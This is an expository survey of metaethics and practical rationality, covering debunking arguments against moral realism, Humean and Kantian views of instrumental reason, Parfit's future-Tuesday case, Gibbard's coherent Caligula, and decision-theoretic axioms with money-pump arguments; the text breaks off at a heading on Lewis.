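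Quasi-realists may not even capture what ordinary speakers mean when they say that morality is independent of our minds. Quasi-realists treat this as itself a moral claim. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most of us take it to be a claim *about* morality, and that quasi-realists have no plausible explanation of why so many people would misunderstand their own words.

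T. M. Scanlon tries to keep independent moral truths without reinterpreting them as attitudes. He thinks different subjects have different standards of truth, so moral truths do not have to meet those of science. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that this "relaxed" realism avoids Street's dilemma as she states it, because it does not say that selection tracked moral truth. But relaxed realism assumes that reason could have taken only one form, which is also hard to believe of an evolved faculty.

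### Is realism common sense?

Quasi-realists try to preserve talk of moral truth because morality seems objective. Someone who wonders whether to report a friend's crime seems to be trying to find something out rather than choosing how to feel. Realists often say that this appearance counts in favor of their view, so anti-realists have to argue people out of it.

In *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, Levy and Weinshtock Saadon (2023) argue that if natural selection explains why moral thinking feels objective, that feeling no longer supports realism. Neither realism nor its denial would then be the default view.

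Their argument has less to prove than Street's because it doesn't have to show that evolution made anyone's values inaccurate. A realist therefore cannot answer it merely by explaining how evolution could have led people to value good things. But the argument does depend on Joyce's hypothesis that selection produced the sense of objectivity, and the evidence for that is weak.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one kind of support for realism is unreliable. That could still be a serious loss. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon report that, on some views, all the main positive arguments for realism ultimately depend on common sense and how morality initially appears.

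### Two communities and the word "good"

Two communities might both use the word "good" to praise people, bring up children and decide what to do, while one community's attitudes attach the word to whatever reduces suffering and the other's attach it to whatever brings honour to the group. Street uses a case like this, without specifying the two properties, against naturalists who say that our actual attitudes determine which natural property "good" refers to.

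These naturalists can say that reducing suffering would still have been good if we had cared only about honour, because *our* word "good" refers to reducing suffering even when we use it to describe situations in which people have other attitudes. This makes goodness sound independent of attitudes, but members of the other community can say the same about honour. Street thinks the two communities mean different things by "good" and so do not disagree, and that no standard independent of all their attitudes determines whose sense of the word is better. She therefore does not count these naturalists as realists.

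In *Good as Usual*, Williamson (2025) defends them with an argument from his earlier paper, based on a well-known thought experiment about a distant planet. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ, and the inhabitants call it "water". When we say "Water is H2O" and they say "Water is XYZ", nobody is mistaken and we do not disagree. But it does not follow that the chemical composition of water depends on us. People determine what their words mean without thereby determining whether what they say is true. Similarly, the two communities could be stating truths about different properties, and neither set of truths need depend on anyone's attitudes.

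Williamson grants that "good" might then be parochial, meaning it refers to something that matters mainly to the people who use the word. He thinks much evaluation is like this. When a leopard chases an impala, catching it would be good from the leopard's point of view and bad from the impala's. Both assessments are correct, and what nourishes or kills an animal does not depend on what anyone thinks. He adds that people might later reason their way from parochial values to more universal ones, as physicists went beyond the way things look from Earth. He says evolution sets no particular limit on how far they could get.

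Williamson is right that these views meet Street's definition of realism, which requires only that some evaluative truths be independent of our attitudes. But many realists also want to say that the community devoted to honour is mistaken. The comparison with water does not support that claim, because the people who drink XYZ are not mistaken about anything.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

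Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that Williamson has answered Street and agrees that this kind of realism is easy to establish. But he objects that such realism does not settle what to do.

Suppose a traveller has visited both communities and can save five people only by killing one. She knows that she ought to kill the one, in our sense of "ought", and that she ought not to in the other community's sense, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin". She has all the facts about both properties and still has to decide whether to kill. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help her decide, because it is equally true that she ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

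Clarke-Doane is not asking whether her knowledge would motivate her, since someone can feel drawn towards an act while still deliberating about it. He considers several other ways in which a realist might settle her question:

- *Our property is more natural.* Williamson suggests that one community's word might match the real divisions in the world better. If this is a purely descriptive point, it seems irrelevant to what she should do. Matti Eklund gives the example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. Nobody would think that one has better taste because its word picks out a more fundamental property. If "natural" is itself a normative term, it has a twin as well.
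- *There is no twin property.* She still has to decide whether to be guided by the only one there is.
- *Knowing that she ought to kill the one just is settling the question.* If "settling" is a factual relation, there is a twin relation too. If it means making a commitment, then what ended her deliberation was a commitment and not a piece of knowledge.

Clarke-Doane suspects that we may not need to know moral facts to decide what to do, either. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she is able to help. She doesn't seem to also need to know that helping would be good.

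He concludes that only expressivists avoid the problem, provided they treat "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. Answering that question means forming an intention. The traveller cannot both kill the one and not kill him, so once she has formed an intention, the question is settled for her.

This gives expressivism some support, because expressivism explains why a decision ends deliberation when one more fact would not. But a realist can agree that deciding differs from believing and still hold that "ought" describes a fact. If the traveller knows that she ought to kill the one and refuses, the realist can say she has made a mistake. Members of the other community will say she has avoided a mistake-twin, and the realist has no neutral way to show that his kind of mistake is the one to avoid. The expressivist has no neutral way to show this either, but she can plan to kill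 the one, or plan not to, and disagree with anyone who plans otherwise.

The argument also does not favour anti-realism in general. As Clarke-Doane says, it assumes only that moral judgements state facts, whether or not those facts depend on attitudes. It therefore applies to Street's constructivism too, since Beth could know exactly what follows from her deepest values and still ask whether to act on them. Expressivists still need an answer to the Frege-Geach problem, because people also use "ought" when they are not deciding anything. Someone could accept Clarke-Doane's point about decisions and still think that most moral sentences describe facts.

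## Whether instrumental rationality leaves final ends free

On Street's constructivism, a sadist whose values all fit together has reason to torture people, and nothing in his own outlook implies otherwise. Many philosophers think this is wrong because reason rules out some ends. On the Humean view, the sadist can use reason to get what he wants, but reason doesn't require him to want something else. Both sides usually agree that rational agents take the means to their ends. They disagree about whether accepting this also commits someone to limits on which ends to have.

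### What the instrumental principle requires

Suppose Martin intends to kill his uncle and believes that he will succeed only if he buys poison, but he does not intend to buy any. His attitudes clash, though it would be far worse if he fixed the problem by going to the shop. He breaks the instrumental principle:

*If you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, rationality requires you to intend the means or give up the end.*

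The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the principle has to mention a belief about what it is necessary to *intend*. A dentist may know that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Similarly, a new doctoral student need not intend now to submit the final paperwork if she trusts herself to do it in a few years.

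Philosophers disagree about how much the word "requires" covers:

- *Narrow scope.* If Martin intends to kill his uncle and believes that this requires intending to buy poison, then rationality requires him to intend to buy it.
- *Wide scope.* Rationality requires Martin not to combine the intention to kill and the belief about poison with a failure to intend to buy it.

On the narrow reading, Martin's plan to murder his uncle and his belief that he needs poison require him to buy it. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to buy poison simply because he has decided on a murder. On the wide reading, he can satisfy the requirement by intending to buy the poison, giving up the murder or revising his belief. Since he can satisfy it by giving up the murder, it does not follow that he has any reason to buy poison.

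The wide reading also has problems. Suppose Martin cannot change either his intention or his belief. He can then comply only by intending to buy poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* points out that if he ought to comply, and ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy poison after all. Michael Bratman answers that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and that someone who cannot change an end is not governing himself in that part of his life. One could also deny that coherence requirements give people reasons at all.

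Another complaint is that the three ways out are not equally rational. If Martin disliked the shop and so talked himself into thinking he could manage without poison, he would satisfy the wide requirement by reasoning badly. But he would break a different rule about following the evidence, so the wide reading can survive this complaint if the requirement is only one part of rationality.

Neither reading rules out killing the uncle. Kant compared a doctor who wants to cure a patient with a poisoner who wants to kill one, and both are incoherent in the same way if they neglect the necessary means. Showing that reason condemns the poisoner's end therefore takes more than the instrumental principle.

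### Hume on passion and reason

Hume gave the classic argument that reason cannot condemn it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood.
2. So something can conflict with reason only if it can be true or false.
3. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but passions, intentions and actions do not represent anything.
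4. So passions, intentions and actions cannot conflict with reason.

If a traveller believes there is a bridge ahead and there isn't, her belief is false, but her wish to cross the river is not false even if she can't cross it. Hume accepted the consequence that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not being unreasonable.

Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants a thing that does not exist or chooses means that will not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who intends to stay on a certain highway because he wrongly believes it leads to Memphis. Hume thought that, strictly speaking, only the driver's belief is unreasonable.

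This argument threatens the instrumental principle as well as moral requirements. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window. Instead, he sits on the windowsill and sings until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that he is not irrational or that the case is impossible. Many scholars therefore read Hume as doubting that practical reason exists, a more radical view than most Humeans hold.

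The case of the singing man is a good reason to reject step 2, because his attitudes conflict with one another even though none of them is false. But a Humean can give up that step and still say that no final end is irrational by itself, because an end can conflict only with something else.

If Hume's argument worked, nobody would be irrational merely for lacking a moral end or having an immoral one. But it would not follow that cruelty is acceptable. Hume thought cruelty was a vice and that people recognise vices through their feelings.

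### Williams and the motives people already have

Bernard Williams asked what people have reason to do, rather than what makes them irrational. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could motivate them to do it. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires.

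Sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact. If a woman wants a gin and tonic but mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, she has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Besides finding means to an end, deliberation can work out what the end involves. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who wants to respect a friend's privacy and concludes that he should knock before entering her room. In this situation, knocking is part of respecting her, not a way to bring about respect later. Williams likewise thought that people could use imagination to work out what their ends really involve.

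Bernard Williams's main argument is that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts. He discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Other people can call him selfish and brutal, and say that it would be better if he changed. But Williams denied that the man has a reason to treat her better if nothing he cares about could lead him to do so by sound deliberation. Such a reason could not explain anything he might do unless he first acquired a new motive.

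Piper concludes in *The Problem of Moral Justification* that an instrumental justification yields specifically moral results only if it already restricts which ends people have. For example, someone who cares a lot about ending famine may have good reason to give her money away. But someone who cares more about expensive tastes, or about securing her family against emergencies, may not even recognise that reason as an argument for giving away her own.

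Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in 1986 that his test does not by itself exclude universal moral reasons. If every rational person could come to care about morality by thinking clearly, everyone would pass the test. To exclude such reasons, Williams needed a further argument that reasoning cannot make someone care about morality when their motives are hostile to it. If Williams was right about reasons, the husband has a moral reason to change only if he could come to recognize it through reasoning, and we cannot know whether he could without knowing what reasoning can do.

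### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain like anyone else.

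Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so chooses agony next Tuesday over mild pain on another day. Hume could not criticise this choice, because the man has no false beliefs. Parfit thinks it is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. In later work, Parfit (2001) defends a value-based theory, on which practical reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing, not from the agent's desires, so the man ought to care about next Tuesday because of what agony is like.

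Parfit is therefore accusing the man of failing to respond to reasons, a failure that Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish from incoherence. Humeans can reply that this begs the question, since they deny that such reasons exist. Some philosophers instead look for a formal constraint on preferences that the man violates.

Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the case seems clear only because Parfit left out so much. She distinguishes two ways of filling it in. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self arranges the agony and his Tuesday self tries desperately to cancel it, like two agents fighting over one body. In the other, he stays indifferent even while the pain is happening, as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that an odd evolutionary history gave him a regular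 cycle of detachment. She thinks that Indy, once fully described, is very strange but not making a mistake.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He cares less about Tuesday's pain because he experiences it differently. Chappell tests this by giving Indy a choice between two experiences produced by a machine:

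- Intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself.
- Moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Chappell is right that Indy does not make Parfit's man look reasonable. Street can still say that Parfit's man makes no mistake by his own standards, and that people find this hard to accept because nearly everyone cares about their own future pain. Natural selection would have favoured that concern whether or not there were an independent reason for it. Street's Darwinian dilemma therefore also challenges the strong intuition against the man, but someone who already rejects the dilemma has no reason to distrust that intuition.

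If Parfit is right, the Humean view is false, because at least one consistent pattern of final ends is irrational. But this would not show that anyone must have moral ends. A man could care equally about every day of his own life without caring at all about anyone else's. To criticise him in the same way, Parfit would need to show that who feels a pain matters as little as which day it falls on. Egoists think it matters a great deal who feels it, and Sidgwick could not show that they were irrational.

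### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. The real emperor had a reputation for cruelty, but he probably also wanted admiration, safety and company. Gibbard's Caligula has no other ends that his cruelty could interfere with. He knows exactly what his victims feel, reasons well, and always takes the best means to torture them.

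On Parfit's value-based theory, the victims' agony gives Caligula strong reasons to stop, whatever he wants. He knows the facts that give him these reasons and is not moved by them, so his end is irrational as well as cruel. Most people want to say this, and it seems a serious problem for Humeans that they cannot.

Street accepts this implication but thinks it is less troubling than it seems. People who hear about the coherent Caligula tend to picture an ordinary human tyrant, who almost certainly has other values that conflict with his cruelty. Even on Street's theory, that tyrant probably has reason to stop. A creature with no such values would be more alien than anyone we have ever met. We could hate him, fight him and lock him up, but on Street's view he would not be mistaken about his own reasons.

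This explains only part of the intuition. It is hard to imagine a mind with only one value, but many people also think that a victim's screams are a reason for *anyone* to stop, however alien. Street can only reject that thought as false, and further details about Caligula's psychology do not obviously weaken it.

A Humean could also hold that Caligula acts wrongly even though he has no reason to stop. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules of etiquette apply to people regardless of what they want, though someone who cares nothing for etiquette may have no reason to follow them. Moral rules might apply to Caligula in the same way. The drawback is that it would not always be rational to be moral, as Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental* about the view that practical rationality is entirely instrumental.

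### Korsgaard's argument that some ends must be required

The cases of the Tuesday man and Caligula depend on intuitions about particular ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, tries instead to show that Humeans are not entitled to the one requirement that most of them accept. Her argument can be set out in steps:

1. A principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
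2. Suppose a person's end is simply whatever desire moves her most strongly. Then she can never knowingly fail to take the means to her end, because whatever she does shows that a different desire was stronger.
3. So having an end must involve more than having a desire that wins. The person must commit herself to the end and regard it as something she has reason to pursue.
4. So the instrumental principle can bind her only if there are also principles that direct her to adopt certain ends.

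She illustrates step 2 with a woman who decides to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If the woman's end is whatever she most desires at that moment, her end is to get away, and walking off is an effective means to it. We can call her irrational only if her decision still has some authority over her when the fear takes over.

Korsgaard also criticises rationalists who treat the principle as just another fact about what people ought to do. She objects that someone could accept that fact and still ask why she should apply it to her own conduct. Korsgaard thinks the principle gets its authority from the agent's own commitment to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that anyone who asks why she should apply such a fact has not understood that normative facts are facts about how one must act.

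Step 3 is persuasive about commitment, because deciding to ride a roller coaster clearly differs from feeling like riding one. But people can commit to ends in which they see nothing good. A man might resolve to humiliate a rival while thinking he has no reason to do it. He can still be incoherent if he neglects the necessary means, so the principle seems to apply even to ends the agent does not regard as worth pursuing.

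Step 4 does not follow either if the principle is only a coherence requirement. Someone who believes two contradictory horoscopes breaks a rule of consistency, even if there is no reason to believe either of them. Similarly, Martin's attitudes can be incoherent even if there is no reason for him to kill his uncle.

Korsgaard has a better case if the principle is about reasons. People often say that a reason to pursue an end gives one a reason to take the means, but this provides no reason to take the means unless there is already a reason to pursue the end. Humeans can answer that desires supply these first reasons, and that no one is required to have one desire rather than another. They then need to defend the claim that merely wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it, which the case of Caligula makes harder to accept.

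If Korsgaard's argument worked, it would show that reason requires some ends, but not that these include treating other people well. She needs a separate argument to derive morality from agency.

### Dreier's argument that a desire is not enough

James Dreier argued in 1997 that Humeans cannot explain the instrumental principle as they explain other norms, by saying that it applies to people because they want to achieve their ends.

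Suppose Ruth intends to pass an exam and knows that she will pass only if she decides to study. She keeps her intention to pass but does not decide to study. Giving her a new desire, to do whatever instrumental rationality requires, would not help. Deciding to study would be a means to satisfying this desire too, but Ruth does not move from ends to means, so she would treat the new end as she treated the old one. Adding a further desire to satisfy the new desire would fail for the same reason.

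The argument resembles an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll in which Achilles tries to persuade a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a valid argument. The tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the earlier premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses to draw the conclusion. However many premises he accepts, he also has to infer the conclusion from them.

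Rationalists like Korsgaard can welcome Dreier's result. If one requirement of reason does not rest on any desire, Humeans cannot reject moral requirements merely because those do not rest on desires either. Dreier himself draws the more Humean conclusion that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He thinks the instrumental principle is special because nobody could give Ruth a reason to do anything unless she could move from ends to means. Morality does not seem indispensable in this way, since someone who cares nothing for it can still respond to reasons to study or to see a doctor.

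The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this follows. Perhaps nobody can respond to reasons without being disposed to take means to ends, but that does not settle what there is reason to do. The tortoise needs to be able to draw inferences, yet it would be odd to conclude that people have reasons for belief only when they draw inferences. Similarly, the agony of Caligula's victims could be a reason to stop even if responding to it requires some ability to act on one's ends. So Dreier's argument removes a quick objection to moral requirements but does not support them.

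### Do Humeans need the principle?

Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), gives a more radical reply to both arguments. He denies that there is any instrumental requirement of reason, so Humeans have nothing to explain. He says that a genuine requirement must be possible to violate, and that any reasoning person must be able to see that it is reasonable. He argues that no version of the instrumental requirement meets both conditions.

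On the first version of the instrumental requirement, which is about desires, you must either take the necessary means to whatever you want or stop wanting it. It is possible to violate this requirement, but the requirement is unreasonable. Someone who wants world peace and believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population should not do so, and does not have to stop wanting peace.

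A version of the instrumental principle about intentions is reasonable, but Finlay thinks you cannot violate it. On his view, intending an end consists in intending to do what you believe is necessary for it. If a smoker resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette, knowing that this breaks the resolution, he no longer has that intention. He may wish that he did, or tell himself that this cigarette will be the last. Korsgaard's woman likewise no longer intends to ride the roller coaster when she walks away.

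Finlay thinks talk of "ought" and "irrational" can still be useful. "You ought to study" can mean that studying serves the end of passing. We can also call the smoker irrational to criticise him from the standpoint of his calmer and more stable desires.

Finlay's account of the smoker is plausible, but Broome's singing man is a harder case, because Finlay would have to say that the man no longer intends to live. If every apparent violation counts as a change of mind, it is difficult to see what could count against the theory. Forgotten intentions are also a problem. Someone who intends to buy milk on the way home may get distracted and drive past the shop. Finlay suggests that either her memory failed or she did not really intend to buy milk at that moment, but neither description fits perfectly.

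If Finlay is right, rationalists can no longer argue that anyone who accepts one command of pure reason should be open to others. But moral requirements could still exist, since an argument against the instrumental principle doesn't rule out every other principle.

Humeans can also, more modestly, accept the instrumental principle as a coherence requirement that holds whatever people desire, and deny that anything similar dictates final ends. They must then give up the claim that *all* norms come from desire. But a rule against combining certain attitudes is very different from a rule about what to want, and Korsgaard and Dreier have not shown that the first entails the second.

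As Sylvan reports, many philosophers once held that practical rationality is entirely instrumental, but most who write about coherence now accept other requirements besides the instrumental principle. One is to intend what you believe you ought to do. If Martin believes that he ought to leave his uncle alone, he is incoherent as long as he plans the murder, however efficiently he goes about it. He could become coherent by giving up the plan or by ceasing to believe that murder is wrong.

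## What coherent preference requires of final ends

Preferences can clash just as intentions can. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will prefer another drink whichever one she chooses, though none of these preferences is odd by itself. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, states rules against such clashes as exact axioms. If those axioms excluded some final ends, an agent like Gibbard's Caligula might be incoherent after all.

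Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think that some combinations are irrational but no single preference can be. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes decision theory as a precise version of the moderate view.

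### The axioms

The axioms apply to preferences between prospects. A prospect is either a certain outcome or a lottery over several outcomes. "A ≽ B" means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and "A ≻ B" means that she prefers A to B. "ApC" is a lottery that gives A with probability *p* (between 0 and 1) and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
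| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead. | If A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC |

Independence is the easiest axiom to violate. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She might also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she now risks getting nothing either way. But the second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options. Many people have preferences of this kind, and the economist Maurice Allais used them to challenge the axiom.

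A fourth axiom, continuity, rules out treating one outcome as infinitely worse than another. Someone violates it if she prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

### A circle that costs money

Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends these axioms mainly by arguing that people who violate them could end up paying for what they already have. In his example, set in 1955, an academic has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could also give her an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because in each case the extra prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra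 $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in prestige.

She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to swap back to the full one. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The dean's plan would not work on someone who knew about it. She would foresee that if she took the associate professorship, she would then pay for the full one. So she would stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a post she prefers to her original one.

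Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers, and the dean announces them all in advance:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for the associate professorship at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. If the dean offered her the assistant professorship, she would take it. So when he offers the associate professorship, she is in effect choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate. At the start, then, her choice is between ending up with the associate professorship and paying $20 to keep the full one. She prefers the second, so she pays $20 for a post she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

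The argument needs several assumptions:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If she prefers one post to another, she would give up at least some small sum to get it.
- She expects to choose rationally later, as long as she has not already done something irrational.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what she can still get, not on what she has already turned down.
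- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force her to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck.

He defends independence in a similar way. Suppose the woman who dislikes risk holds a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. A dealer says that if she reaches the toss, he will offer her $1 million instead. She knows she would accept, so her ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the one-in-three chance of $3 million it gave her before. She therefore pays him a small fee not to make the offer, though she could have kept the coin toss for free by turning him down.

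### Avoiding the loss

The academic could decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it would let her keep the full professorship for free. Gustafsson replies that when the dean finally offers the assistant professorship, she prefers it to the post she holds, and it would be irrational to choose against that preference just because she once made a plan. If making the plan changes what she prefers, she keeps the full professorship for free only by giving up her circular preferences.

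In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz agrees that rationality does not require people to be resolute, but he questions whether being exploitable always proves someone irrational. *Rational choice* defends a definition of rationality that allows cyclic preferences, on which an agent is irrational only if her choices could lead to an outcome she would not have chosen from all those available at the start. Suppose she would accept one unit of pain for $2, and a second unit for another $2, but would rather have no pain and no money than two units and $4. Her preferences form a cycle, but if she would be content with any of the three outcomes when choosing among them all, she cannot end up with one she would have rejected. Her preferences may seem strange, but they do not show that she is defeating her own ends.

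Completeness is open to a different objection. A student may be unable to compare a place at medical school with one at a music conservatoire. If she were indifferent between them, adding $20 to one should make her prefer it, but she may still prefer neither. This seems to show that rational people can have incomplete preferences. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the example could equally show that rational preferences can violate transitivity. If preferring neither option counts as indifference, she is indifferent between medicine and music, and between music and medicine with $20, but she still prefers medicine with $20 to medicine without it.

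Suppose the student trades medicine for music, and then music for medicine minus $20. She has not acted against any preference, but she is worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by making a plan and following it unless she comes to prefer something else. Gustafsson admits that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option that one likes neither more nor less.

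He may be right that she is free to abandon her plan, but she can also rationally keep to it and so avoid the loss. Unlike the academic, she never has to refuse something she prefers. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case against circular preferences.

### What the utility function leaves open

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, a representation theorem shows that a utility function *u* describes them. It assigns a number to each outcome *o* so that

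A ≽ B if and only if Σ P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*)

Here P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under prospect A. Each sum is an expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent therefore prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

We can find the numbers by asking about lotteries. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between some middling outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the theorem shows only that the agent acts *as if* she were maximising utility. Utility in this sense is not pleasure or benefit, and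 she need never think about it.

The theorem does not limit which outcomes can have high utility. A doctor who wants as many as possible of a hundred patients to recover and a poisoner who wants as few as possible to recover can both have coherent preferences.

| Outcome | Doctor's utility | Poisoner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| All recover | 1 | 0 |
| Half recover | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| None recover | 0 | 1 |

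One treatment is certain to save half the patients, and another has an even chance of saving all or none. The doctor chooses the certain one because its expected utility for her is 0.7, while the gamble's is 0.5. The poisoner's utilities are always 1 minus hers, so he prefers the gamble, at 0.5, to the certain treatment, at 0.3. He ranks every pair of prospects in the opposite order from her. Reversing a coherent ranking leaves it coherent, so if her preferences satisfy the axioms, his do too. Gibbard's Caligula could satisfy them in the same way.

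### Maurice and the mountains

Broome argues that this moderate Humean position is unstable. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. Maurice prefers staying at home to Rome because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences are circular, but they seem reasonable.

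The obvious way to defend Maurice is to describe his options more finely. Staying at home after refusing Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after refusing the mountains is another, because only the second is cowardly. His ranking is then:

home after refusing Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home after refusing the mountains

The circle has disappeared. But anyone can use the same trick. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault and Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Volkswagen are different outcomes. Broome's argument is roughly this:

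1. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, they can redescribe any circle so that it disappears, and transitivity forbids nothing.
2. So if transitivity is to forbid anything, there must be differences between outcomes that do not justify a preference.
3. It is irrational to prefer one outcome to another solely because of such a difference.
4. So some preferences are irrational by themselves, which Humeans deny.

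Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans. He would let Maurice distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice makes one of them worse.

This criterion is hard to apply without already knowing which preferences are rational. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies distinguishing the outcomes. If it does, Broome has to explain why Herb's dislike of certain pairs of shares doesn't also justify distinguishing outcomes.

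Gustafsson also needs a limit on what people may care about. Otherwise, the academic could escape his argument by saying that she prefers not to be someone who paid for what she could have kept. He answers that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, and he acknowledges that his answer goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. So his defence of the axioms supports Broome's claim that coherence depends on some judgement about ends.

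One of several Humean replies comes from James Dreier, who thinks transitivity still constrains Maurice after Maurice redescribes his options. Maurice must now prefer staying home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. He could never face that choice, since if mountaineering were on offer he would not be refusing Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward and ask himself whether he would like that better than mountaineering. If he wouldn't, his preferences are still intransitive. Filipović objects that Herb could have suitable imaginary preferences too, and that his investments would look no more sensible.

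Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Once Maurice has given that description, he cannot add new distinctions to avoid circular preferences. Judging whether a description is good requires a separate theory. Filipović objects that Herb may truly care which shares he is turning down, and if he does, his description is complete and his preferences are coherent.

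A Humean can accept that result. If Herb cares about the pairing for its own sake, he is odd but coherent. If he cares only about his returns, the pairing is not part of what he wants, and his preferences are circular. Herb's own psychology then limits the descriptions, rather than a standard of what is worth caring about. This reply requires caring to be more than a disposition to choose, since Herb would make the same choices in both cases. Filipović prefers to give up fine-grained descriptions altogether and accept that transitivity is required only in some kinds of decision.

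Even if Broome is right, the limit on ends may be very slight. It might rule out caring which shares appear next to which, or caring less about pain because it will come on a Tuesday, as Parfit's man does. But the doctor and the poisoner both care about how many patients recover, and nobody thinks a difference in that number is too trivial to justify a preference. To condemn the poisoner, we would need a principle about which way his preference should go. Transitivity can have content without such a principle.

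### Lewis on desire and belief

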